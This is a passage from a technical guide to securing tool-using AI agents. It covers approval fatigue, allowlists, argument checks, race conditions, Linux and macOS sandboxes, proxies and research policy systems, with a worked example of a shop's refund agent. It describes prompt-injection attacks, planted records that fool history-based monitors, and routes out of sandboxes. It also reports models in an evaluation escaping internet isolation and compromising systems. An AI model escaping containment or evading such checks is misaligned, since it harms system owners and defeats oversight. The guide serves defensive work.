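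Each saved rule means fewer prompts, but it extends a decision about one request to requests that nobody has seen yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that these options "silently widen the trusted surface". For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness and should not count as a stable preference. OpenCode's documentation advises users to review broad approvals and remove those they no longer need. A team could make this review easier by recording who added each rule and for which task.

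In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Allow rules normally take effect before the classifier sees a command, so a rule allowing `python` would let any Python code run without review. To limit this risk, auto mode ignores allow rules that are known to permit arbitrary code.

To do this, Anthropic needs a list of programs that can run arbitrary code, which is itself a kind of denylist. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard command that can do so, and reported the omission to Anthropic. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic had already called the measure best-effort and conceded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

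### How much protection asking provides

In the three-list arrangement, the harness asks someone before running a command that neither the denylist nor the allowlist covers. Chen and Lin argue that this adds little protection because users approve 93% of requests, which they attribute to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. In their view, the ask list has largely become a second allowlist, so the denylist has to provide most of the protection.

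Anthropic gives the 93% figure in one sentence of its post on how it built auto mode, without explaining how it calculated the figure or how many users and requests it covers. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic gives a newer figure of 97%, also without describing its method.

Both numbers show that prompts rarely stop anything, but not that people approve without reading. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who judges them perfectly will approve 95%. According to the August post, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this rejection rate as a sign that people look more closely at plans, but a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers a different approach.

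To tell fatigue from good judgment, we need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse. The August post describes an experiment that Anthropic commissioned to measure this. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their attention seemed to fade, since they refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

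This result is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it probably overstates how careless people are at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The developers described their own habits and were not a representative sample. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions ran without individual approval, and in 31, the approval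 prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

A language model doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement on running with no checks, and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

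Users can also write rules about consequences in plain language, so that they don't have to judge each command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people who had no professional background in software. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own policies blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. Rules about consequences avoid the mismatch between a command's wording and its effect, but people can still leave things out of them.

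These are reasons for a harness to ask for approval rarely. If it asks about every file edit, people have little attention left for a prompt about a deletion. It can ask less often if an allowlist of narrow rules covers routine requests and a sandbox limits what approved commands can affect.

### A short denylist as a backstop

Denylists can still be useful. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls a short list of hard refusals a reasonable first step for a team just getting started. But he would use an allowlist for an agent that can run shell commands, because the agent "will always find the command you didn't think to forbid".

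Thakker's allowlist covers the project's build, test and formatting tools, read-only git commands, and file edits inside the repository. The agent has to ask before it does anything else. He also wants the agent to work in a disposable environment, which limits the damage if a test script does something unexpected.

A denylist can still be useful alongside such a policy. Deny rules usually take priority over allow rules, so a careless approval may not override a refusal. In OpenCode, for example, a user's choice to always allow a broad pattern never overrides a configured refusal. Claude Code lets an administrator set deny rules that no user or project settings can cancel. However, without managed settings or a business login, an extension the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

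A denylist is also an easy way to prevent ordinary accidents. If an agent usually deletes files with one command, refusing that command will prevent many accidental deletions, though it won't stop a determined attacker. For this purpose, a short list is easier to keep correct, and its maintainers are less likely to mistake it for complete protection.

Deny rules work best when they name a whole tool. A harness offers a fixed set of tools, each with one name, so a rule that refuses `issue_refund` blocks every call to that tool, whatever the arguments. In Claude Code, such a rule also removes the tool from the list of tools given to the model. But an agent that also has a shell may still be able to produce the same effect with a command.

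### A tool allowlist for the support agent

The support agent has no shell, which makes its allowlist much easier to write than a coding agent's. The shop can list the three tools by name and refuse everything else:

```python
ALLOWED_TOOLS = {"look_up_order", "issue_refund", "send_email"}

def run_tool(request):
    name = request["name"]
    if name not in ALLOWED_TOOLS:
        log.warning("refused tool request: %s", name)
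        return "This tool is not available."
    return TOOLS[name](**request["input"])
```

The second list keeps a new tool unavailable until somebody permits it. The dictionary `TOOLS` already limits the agent to registered functions, but developers add to `TOOLS` whenever they write a new function, and the harness might add entries automatically when it connects to an MCP server. The shop can require the support team's approval for any change to the second list.

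The allowlist has no wildcards. A pattern such as `get_*` can permit tools that do more than read data, because a tool's author chooses its name and could give the name `get_ready` to a tool that deletes records. A pattern that covers a whole MCP server would also permit any tool that the server adds later.

There is no ask list either, because the customer is the only person in the conversation and she shouldn't approve her own refund. Anthropic's documentation for agents that developers build in code describes a mode for such cases, `dontAsk`, which refuses any request that no earlier check has approved. The shop could instead refer some requests to its staff, but it should keep these few, or the staff may start approving refunds as automatically as the testers approved commands.

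The harness should also describe only the permitted tools to the model, so that it doesn't waste time requesting the others. The harness still has to check each request, because the model can output any tool name. The log of refused requests shows when the list is too narrow. If `cancel_order` appears there 30 times in a week, the shop has probably forgotten to permit a tool that customers need.

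Before approving the three entries, the support team should look up each one in the inventory, because permitting a tool permits every effect that its code can produce:

| Entry | Effects that it permits |
|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | the metrics request at site 3 |
| `issue_refund` | the payment at site 1 and, if that fails, the retry at site 5 |
| `send_email` | the new process at site 4 and the email at site 2 |

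The plugins at site 6 aren't in the table because they load at start-up, before the harness checks any tool request. The retry at site 5 doesn't pass through `run_tool` either, so removing `issue_refund` from the list would not stop refunds that are already in the queue.

The list also ignores arguments, so it can't prevent a refund on a stranger's order.

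## Restricting arguments and targets

The shop has to permit `issue_refund` to return the customer's 40 dollars, but the same allowlist entry also permits a refund on a stranger's order, A-1043, or a 90-dollar refund for a 40-dollar kettle. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a task requires a payment and a planted message tells the agent to use a different account. Checking the tool's name can't detect the problem, because the task needs that tool.

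Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured how often lists of allowed tools fail to stop attacks. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether a policy still permitted any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For each task, a language model listed the tools the task needed. Such a list stops an attack only if the attack requires a tool that isn't on it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, the lists blocked between 82.7% and 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that used each task's own tools, and the lists blocked only 32.4% of 212.

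Their own system, Sapien, also limits the arguments and order of calls. It blocked at least 93.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 64.6% on Toolathlon. Agents under its policies completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

### A well-formed call and an authorized one

A harness can easily check a request against the tool's schema, which gives the name and type of each argument. For `issue_refund`, the schema only requires the order to be text and the amount to be a number, so the refund to a stranger passes this check.

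Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, distinguishes a well-formed call from an authorized one. A coding agent can use the log from a failed software build to find which file broke, but it shouldn't use the log to decide whether a change is approved. If the model copies "approved" from the log into a request, the request is well-formed but not authorized. Santos-Grueiro calls this authority laundering, because a value that should serve only as evidence is used to choose or authorize an action. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also distinguishes syntactic validity from semantic authorization, and adds that authorization depends on the purpose and destination of the information in a call.

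The customer's message to the support agent is evidence that her kettle arrived broken, but it can't establish that order A-1043 is hers. To check that, the shop has to compare the identity from her login with the order's owner in its own records.

### A policy for the support agent

Most rules on arguments limit one of six things:

| Kind of limit | Rule for the support agent | What can still go wrong |
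|---|---|---|
| File path | `make_pdf` writes only in the receipts folder | it overwrites another customer's receipt |
| Network domain | the metrics library contacts only the metrics service | it sends that service too much data |
| Recipient | email goes only to the address on the customer's account | the text includes a stranger's details |
| Record identifier | refunds apply only to the customer's own orders | she claims for a kettle that arrived intact |
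| Amount | no refund exceeds 100 dollars, and refunds on an order never exceed its price | small refunds add up across many orders |
| Rate | the agent sends at most three emails per conversation | she starts another conversation |

An amount limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. Otherwise, three refunds of 40 dollars on one 40-dollar kettle would all pass. The refund rules fit in a short function:

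```python
def authorize_refund(order_id, amount, customer_id):
    order_id = order_id.strip().upper()
    amount = Decimal(str(amount))
    order = ORDERS.get(order_id)

    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer_id:
        raise Refused("this customer has no such order")
    if not 0 < amount <= 100:
        raise Refused("the amount is outside the permitted range")
    if order.refunded + amount > order.paid:
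        raise Refused("refunds would exceed the price paid")
    return order_id, amount
```

The harness supplies `customer_id` from the login, so the model can't choose it. Suppose that order A-1042 cost 40 dollars and has had no refund:

| Order and amount requested | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A-1042, 40 dollars | permitted | the order is hers and cost 40 dollars |
| A-1043, 40 dollars | refused | the order belongs to somebody else |
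| A-1042, 90 dollars | refused | the refund would exceed the price paid |

The shop's original gate would have permitted all three, because each is below 100 dollars.

If the order is missing from the records, the function refuses the refund. Checks in the policy language of *LEANGUARD* (2026) likewise fail if an order status or amount is missing or malformed.

Sometimes the shop can remove an argument. `send_email` has a `to` argument, but the agent only needs to write to the customer it is serving. If the function takes the address from her account, the model can't choose the wrong recipient. The order number has to stay because it determines which receipt the email includes. The shop should check that the order belongs to that customer before `make_pdf` starts.

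### Where a value came from and whether the user chose it

A general-purpose assistant has no order table that determines who may receive what. Many defences for such agents check a value's provenance (where it came from) and refuse values from untrusted documents. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a gap in this approach. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a summary to her manager, and the agent might pick the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check would accept the wrong address because the directory is a trusted source.

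Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with a record of what the user authorized. A language model extracts this record from the user's request, and a hand-written directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. IntentFlow blocks a recipient, file path or other target that neither matches the record nor appears in the request.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material, along with 50 benign tasks:

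| Check | Attacks executed | Benign tasks executed |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

CaMeL is an agent design that tracks values and what the agent may do with them. This test used a simplified imitation that required every target to appear word for word in the request, so it rejected 16 benign tasks that referred to a person or a web service by another name. Ameur and colleagues do not claim that IntentFlow is better than CaMeL itself.

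The test also gave IntentFlow a correct record of each user's intent and told it which arguments were targets. When IntentFlow had to infer the role of each argument in six outside connectors, it missed 25.9% of those that conveyed authority, and a missed argument skips the strict check. In a separate test of web addresses, it executed only 14 of 30 benign requests. Asking the user about unresolved addresses raised this to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw are a reason to doubt that assumption.

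On the main benchmark of 200 attacks, a tool allowlist let all 200 through, a provenance check let 101 through and IntentFlow let 24 through. Those 24 attacks all changed content, such as an email's subject or the text of a file, but not the target, so an agent can still send a harmful message to the right person.

A record of the user's intent would not be enough for the shop either. If the customer asks for a refund on order A-1043, IntentFlow would accept the order number because it appears in her request, no matter whose order it is. IntentFlow protects users from an agent's mistakes, but the shop also has to protect itself and its other customers from the user, so it needs the ownership rule as well.

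### Checking the value that the program will use

The same target can have several names. A file path may start in a permitted folder and lead out of it through a link, and two web addresses that look different may lead to the same place. A correct check first reduces each name to one standard, or canonical, form. For the receipts folder, Python can do this in a few lines:

```python
RECEIPTS = Path("/srv/shop/receipts").resolve()

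path = (RECEIPTS / filename).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(RECEIPTS):
    raise Refused("the file is outside the receipts folder")
```

`resolve` follows links and relative steps, so the comparison uses the file's real location. This is more reliable than comparing the path as originally written with the folder's name.

When Ameur and colleagues audited IntentFlow's decisions, they found two mistakes in their own code. It kept stray punctuation at the end of web addresses, and it compared a list of recipients as one string, which let an extra address through. They fixed both before measuring the results above.

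The program then has to use the value it checked. `authorize_refund` returns the cleaned order number and amount, and the caller should pass these to the payment library, not the model's original text. The gate and the library also have to interpret the values the same way. If the gate reads 4000 as cents and the library reads it as dollars, the gate approves $40 and the shop pays $4,000.

Santos-Grueiro's system deals with this by approving an exact effect. For a change to a program's code, it works out which files will change, their contents before and after, and the version of the project. It ties the approval to a digest, a short string computed from these details. If any detail is later altered, the digest changes and the system refuses to run the action. An agent also can't reuse the approval on another version of the project.

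The tests included 400 tasks for coding agents. The agents completed 231 safely, and no unauthorized action got through. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, 61 received no authorization for their effect, and 35 ran but did not achieve the goal. The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the gate and on other code correctly judging which effects are acceptable.

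A check can also become out of date because something else changes. Two requests for a 40-dollar refund on the kettle might arrive at almost the same moment. If the gate checks both before either payment goes through, it finds no earlier refund and permits both. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The shop can prevent it by checking the refund and recording it in one step:

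```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, customer_id):
    with refund_lock:            # one request at a time
        order_id, amount = authorize_refund(
            order_id, amount, customer_id)
        ORDERS[order_id].refunded += amount
    payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The second request has to wait for the lock, and the function then finds that the customer has already had her 40 dollars. The function records each refund before paying it, so a payment with an unknown outcome still counts toward the limit. *Agenra* (2026), a language for such policies, also counts an attempt against its quota when the outcome is unknown. If the payment company confirms that a refund failed, the shop can subtract the amount from the recorded total.

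The sketch leaves out the retry queue. The nightly job should recheck the order's owner and the current ceiling just before it pays, and it shouldn't add the amount to `refunded` a second time. Each queue entry must include the customer's identity so that the job can check the owner.

According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the first study of these flaws in language-model agents was *Mind the Gap* (2025), which tested agents on 66 tasks. The study combined three remedies: rewriting the user's request, monitoring whether the relevant state had changed, and merging a check and an action into one tool. Together they reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The rewritten request tells the model to check the current state immediately before it acts, but the model may not do so, whereas a lock in the tool's own code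 doesn't depend on the model.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some calls are harmful only because of what the agent did before. When a conversation begins, the support agent has no order details to leak. Once `look_up_order` has returned some, the model could put them in any later request. The shop might therefore refuse outbound requests after the agent has read customer data, with a few exceptions:

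```python
def authorize_outbound(destination, session):
    exceptions = {PAYMENT_COMPANY, session.customer_email}
    if session.has_read_data and destination not in exceptions:
        raise Refused("customer data may not leave by this route")
```

The rule needs the exceptions because a refund is a web request and would otherwise be blocked. The rule would still block the metrics request at site 3 from the second lookup onward, so the shop would have to decide whether the metrics service may receive order numbers. The harness should keep `has_read_data` set until the conversation ends, because it sends the whole conversation back to the model each time.

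Other history rules limit a call to values that an earlier call returned. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the right recipient into a rule beforehand, but Sapien can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount from that list. A language model writes this policy before the agent reads any outside material, so text planted in that material can't influence the policy. The model sometimes guesses wrongly about data it hasn't seen. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate task.

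A rule may also limit how often an action happens. *LEANGUARD* can permit a change at most once, even if the agent retries after an unclear response. It relies on a journal of earlier events and does not use text in a tool's output as evidence.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) compared rules with and without history on recorded AgentDojo banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule requiring approval for transfers flagged every transfer. It caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 benign runs. A second rule, which flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records, caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 6 benign runs. The benign sample was small, but across 700 benign banking runs with various models, the second rule removed 75 of the first rule's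 false alarms and added none.

The history has to be trustworthy too. Kekatos and colleagues added a line of text, formatted like an account record, that named the attacker as a payee. The second rule then treated the attacker as a known payee and no longer fired in 94.0% of the 403 runs it had flagged. When they changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup the agent had made, the planted line stopped working and the rule caught as many attacks as before. The rule could still fail if an attacker compromised the lookup tool. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) states the general principle that a value gains no authority by reappearing later in the history.

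### Turning a written policy into checks

Many companies have rules like these in a policy document for staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns such a document into checks on tool calls. A language model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person prepared. Ordinary code then compares each rule with the tools' names and arguments, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five readings produced. The finished checks run without a language model.

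Yu and colleagues used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Static verification repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers every tool, and the program can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
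| The rule requires confirmation for a tool that only reads | 5 | 0 |
| No tool in the system can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

The last defect came from a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. The program then merged duplicates, dropped proposals without enough votes, and kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

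If a rule names an argument that the tool doesn't have, it can block every call or permit every call, depending on the kind of rule. Suppose the shop writes a rule about an email's `recipient`, but the argument in `send_email` is called `to`. A rule that requires the recipient to be a customer will block every email, because no `recipient` value exists to match. For the same reason, every email will get past a rule that forbids certain recipients. This second fault is harder to notice, as with a gap in a denylist. A program can detect both faults just by comparing the argument names in the rule with those the tool accepts.

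On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues found a deny rule that checked the wrong argument and replaced it with a broader rule that checked the right one. The number of attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of benign tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. One telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues detected the mistake by applying the rule to old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

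The evaluation of the finished checks compared the agents' actions with a separate set of rules written by people. The share of data changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. The airline agent also made a third as many changes as before, because the checks refused many of them, while the retail agent made nearly as many as before. The starting rates depend on how the policy is read. If a customer's "yes" can cover several announced changes, the starting rates are 36.8% and 13.6%, and the improvement is smaller. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two policy clauses that the program had never turned into rules.

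### What an allowed service can reach

A network allowlist usually names domains, and allowing a domain, like allowing a tool by name, can permit many different operations. An agent with access to `github.com` might download a library, post a comment or publish a private file. Docker's documentation warns that its network filter checks the domain but not the contents of the traffic, so agents could send data out through a broad domain such as `github.com`.

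If the support agent is allowed to reach the payment company's domain, it can perform any operation there that the shop's key allows, which is another reason to remove any permission for payouts. The shop could also use a network proxy, a program between the agent and the internet, to check each request's type and its address within the domain.

The shop may also be unable to block some domains. In GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, nobody can block the agent's access to four kinds of address. One is the customer's own GitLab site, so only the agent's account permissions can limit what it does there.

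An allowed service may also have its own network connections. If the shop moved `make_pdf` to a separate server that downloads images for receipts, the agent could ask that server to fetch an address that the agent can't reach itself. The agent's network filter would record only a permitted connection to the receipt server. Anyone who can choose what a service fetches or runs can use the service's network access, and possibly its credentials. InfoQ (2026), reporting on GitLab's work, notes that even without general internet access, an agent may find an unintended path through package registries and internal development services that an administrator has approved.

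OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Before approving a service, the shop should find out which addresses the service can contact, which programs it can run and whose credentials it uses. The receipt server, for example, might be able to contact only a fixed list of image addresses and have no access to the payment key. If the server can fetch any address it receives, the inventory should list general internet access among the effects of `send_email`.

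## Enforcing limits through the operating system and credentials

The rules in `authorize_refund` protect a payment only if the code calls that function first. The nightly job at site 5 might not call it, and a plugin at site 6 could replace it while the program runs. The shop would have to find all of these routes to close them in the code, and call graphs miss some.

There are fewer places to guard in the operating system than in a program's code. Code in any language, reached by any path, needs a system call to open a file, connect to a network address or start a process. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that a tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all leave a virtual machine as the same file and network operations. A check at that level covers plugins, compiled libraries and strings evaluated as code without anyone having to find them first.

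In return, the shop has to trust the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the restrictions. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the system that Anderson considered too large to verify. A virtual machine reduces this dependence because code inside it runs on a separate kernel and can reach the host computer only through a few channels.

### What each mechanism restricts

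Linux has several mechanisms that developers usually combine, while macOS has one called Seatbelt:

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces (Linux) | which files, processes and network connections a process can see | control how the process uses what it sees |
| Landlock (Linux) | which folders a process can read, write or run programs from, and in newer versions which network ports it can use | tell one website from another |
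| seccomp (Linux) | which system calls a process can make, and with which numbers as arguments | read a file path or the contents of a message |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | files, network connections and processes, through one set of rules | interpret the contents of a request |

A seccomp filter can't read a file path because the path is stored in the program's memory and the filter receives only its location.

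Every process that a restricted process starts inherits these restrictions, as OpenAI notes in its account of building a Windows sandbox for its coding agent Codex. The restrictions would therefore cover `make_pdf` at site 4, even though its code is outside the agent. OpenAI rejected all the existing Windows options and designed its own sandbox.

Bubblewrap, a free program for Linux, sets up namespaces from a single command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows how Codex uses it. Codex makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the project folder writable, and finally makes the folder with git's own data read-only again. The support agent can have a stricter sandbox because the shop knows which folders it needs:

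```bash
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --ro-bind /srv/shop/agent /srv/shop/agent \
  --bind /srv/shop/receipts /srv/shop/receipts \
  --ro-bind /run/shop-proxy /run/shop-proxy \
  --unshare-pid --unshare-net --die-with-parent \
  -- python3 /srv/shop/agent/main.py
```

The process can't see any folder that the command doesn't list. The agent can read its own code and plugin list but can't change them, so a plugin can't add another plugin for the next start. The agent can write only to the receipts folder. `--unshare-net` gives it a network namespace with no route to the outside, so it can connect to the outside only through `/run/shop-proxy`.

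### The outbound proxy

The agent has to reach the payment company, so the shop can't turn the network off. The shop can instead route all traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The payment library sends the proxy the name of the host it needs to connect to, and the proxy looks for that name on its list of allowed hosts. If the name is there, the proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it returns an error.

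Many programs have a setting for a proxy's address, but code can ignore it and connect directly. The network namespace enforces the restriction because a direct connection from inside it has no route out. On Linux, according to a guide to Codex hosted by Mintlify, Codex isolates the network namespace, carries permitted traffic to its proxy through a local socket, and then uses seccomp to stop the command from creating new sockets. On a Mac, the Seatbelt profile refuses everything by default and can allow connections to the proxy's local port alone, according to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI's documentation states that Codex's destination rules also apply to scripts and to any programs that a command starts.

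OpenAI doesn't give its own staff's Codex agents open access to the internet. According to OpenAI, a proxy allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The command lists in coding agents have the same three outcomes.

An ordinary proxy can read the host's name in an encrypted web request, but not the page address or the contents. To read those, it has to decrypt the traffic, which requires every program in the sandbox to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real one. Some programs reject it and stop working. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also read every password and customer record that passes through it, so the shop has to protect the proxy as carefully as it protects that data.

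### A refund and a status query look alike

Suppose the payment company offers these two operations:

```
POST /refunds           {"order": "A-1042", "amount": 40}
GET  /refunds/A-1042
```

Suppose a program sends one request to pay a customer and another to check whether the payment has arrived. In both cases it writes encrypted bytes to an open connection. Landlock, seccomp and an ordinary proxy therefore can't permit one request and refuse the other, nor can they enforce a payment limit of 100 dollars.

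A proxy that decrypts the traffic could do both if somebody wrote rules for this company's format. It still couldn't determine which customer the agent was serving. Hempel and colleagues call this loss of meaning a semantic gap and regard rules on tools and rules at the boundary as complementary.

### The default policy in Codex

A coding agent needs a looser policy than the support agent because nobody knows in advance which programs it will run. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, sets out OpenAI's choice of defaults:

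- Commands can write inside the project folder, or workspace.
- They can read most of the other files on the computer.
- They have no network access.
- They can't change certain configuration folders in the workspace, including `.git` and `.codex`.

Broad read access saves users from listing every compiler, library and settings file that a build needs, but it also exposes private files unrelated to the project. While the network is off, a command can't send those files anywhere itself, although anything it prints goes to the model provider as part of the conversation. Turning the network off also prevents the agent from installing packages. A user who turns it on to install them should limit the destinations, because a command with network access could send out any file it can read.

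Keeping `.git` and `.codex` read-only stops a sandboxed command from making changes that might take effect later in a program that runs outside the sandbox. `.git` can contain hooks, which git runs automatically, and `.codex` contains settings for the agent.

Two read-only folders can't remove this danger altogether, because a coding agent's purpose is to write files that other programs will use. A developer may run the project's code an hour later with all her own permissions. InfoQ reports that in several attacks on coding agents, the agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files or settings that a trusted program outside then used. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this flaw a "trust handoff". The inventory should therefore name the outside programs that read or run the contents of each folder the agent can write to. The support agent's only writable folder contains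 receipts, which the mail library attaches but doesn't run.

A sandbox can also have flaws. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape these barriers.

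### When the sandbox fails to start

A sandbox gives no protection if the program runs outside it. GitLab, a software development platform, runs agent jobs called flows inside a sandbox made by Anthropic. GitLab's guide to checking the sandbox lists three conditions: the job's software image must include the sandbox program, the session must run on one of GitLab's job runners, and the job must have permission to create user and mount namespaces.

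If any of these conditions fails, the flow still runs, but without a sandbox, and none of its network rules apply. One sign is a warning in the job log, which GitLab's documentation gives as "running command directly without sandbox". A team has little reason to read the log of a successful job, so it could write careful network rules and never learn that they weren't in force.

Version 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. An administrator can turn it on for a whole group of projects, and individual projects can't override it. But the setting relies on finding a program with the expected name, and a project that uses its own image or setup script chooses which program that is. GitLab therefore doesn't guarantee complete isolation in those projects.

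Another weakness of setup scripts is that they run before the sandbox starts. According to GitLab's security notes, the access tokens of the person who triggered the flow are present at that time. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs with a colleague's permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applies to starting a sandbox as much as to individual requests. The shop can have its agent test the restrictions before it does anything else, including loading plugins:

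```python
def require_sandbox():
    try:
        open("/srv/shop/agent/write_test", "w").close()
    except OSError:
        pass                              # refused, as it should be
    else:
        sys.exit("files are writable: no sandbox")

    try:
        socket.create_connection(("example.com", 443), timeout=3)
    except OSError:
        return                            # refused, as it should be
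    sys.exit("the network is open: no sandbox")
```

The function tests a file first because the network test can't distinguish a sandbox from an ordinary outage. Ordinary file permissions could also cause the first refusal, so the shop should run the same test once outside the sandbox and confirm that it fails there.

### Adding history and judgement to the boundary

Three designs from late 2026 are meant to give low-level enforcement more information for its decisions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of Strands Box for Macs in October. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, Seatbelt blocks every exit except four checkpoints. Two are interpreters for the agent's shell commands and Python code, and the other two handle its MCP server calls and network traffic. Each checkpoint uses a policy engine that refuses anything no rule permits.

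All four checkpoints write to one history of events, so a rule can connect actions taken by different routes. For example, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script to read it. Another can cap payments at 100 dollars a day. The support agent's `has_read_data` flag is meant to connect actions in the same way, but it records only the reads that the harness detects.

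Files that the user grants directly to the agent are an exception. The operating system still limits access to them, but the policy engine doesn't check reads and writes or record them in its history. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, also acknowledges that Strands Box requires trusting more code than other options do. That code includes interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols, and a bug in any of it could let an action bypass the policy.

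*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) controls an agent's actions at the level of system calls. The kernel pauses a call and passes it to a separate process, which permits or refuses it before it takes effect. A list of 60 general rules allows routine operations such as reading shared libraries. If neither the list nor an earlier decision covers a call, a language model receives the user's task, the tool request and the agent's stated reason, and judges whether the call is necessary and safe. It refuses unsafe calls, and the less necessary a call seems, the more certain the model must be that the call is safe. A proxy decrypts network requests and passes them to the same process.

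A slow, expensive model is practical here because it makes few of the decisions. A typical coding task produced 28,167 decisions, and the model made about eight of them. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending all of them to the model would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about 13 dollars per task. With so few sent to the model, AgentBouncer raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds and added less than half a cent to the cost.

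Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request must go through a monitor on the host. The monitor can release or refuse an effect, and it can also hold one while the agent carries on. It applies a held file change to a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent doesn't need the real answer to a network request, the monitor can hold the request and return a stand-in reply.

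Waiting helps when a first step looks harmless. In one example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a git hook. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, so Kairos holds the change. When the agent later saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and a language model that reviews the held effects discards the hook.

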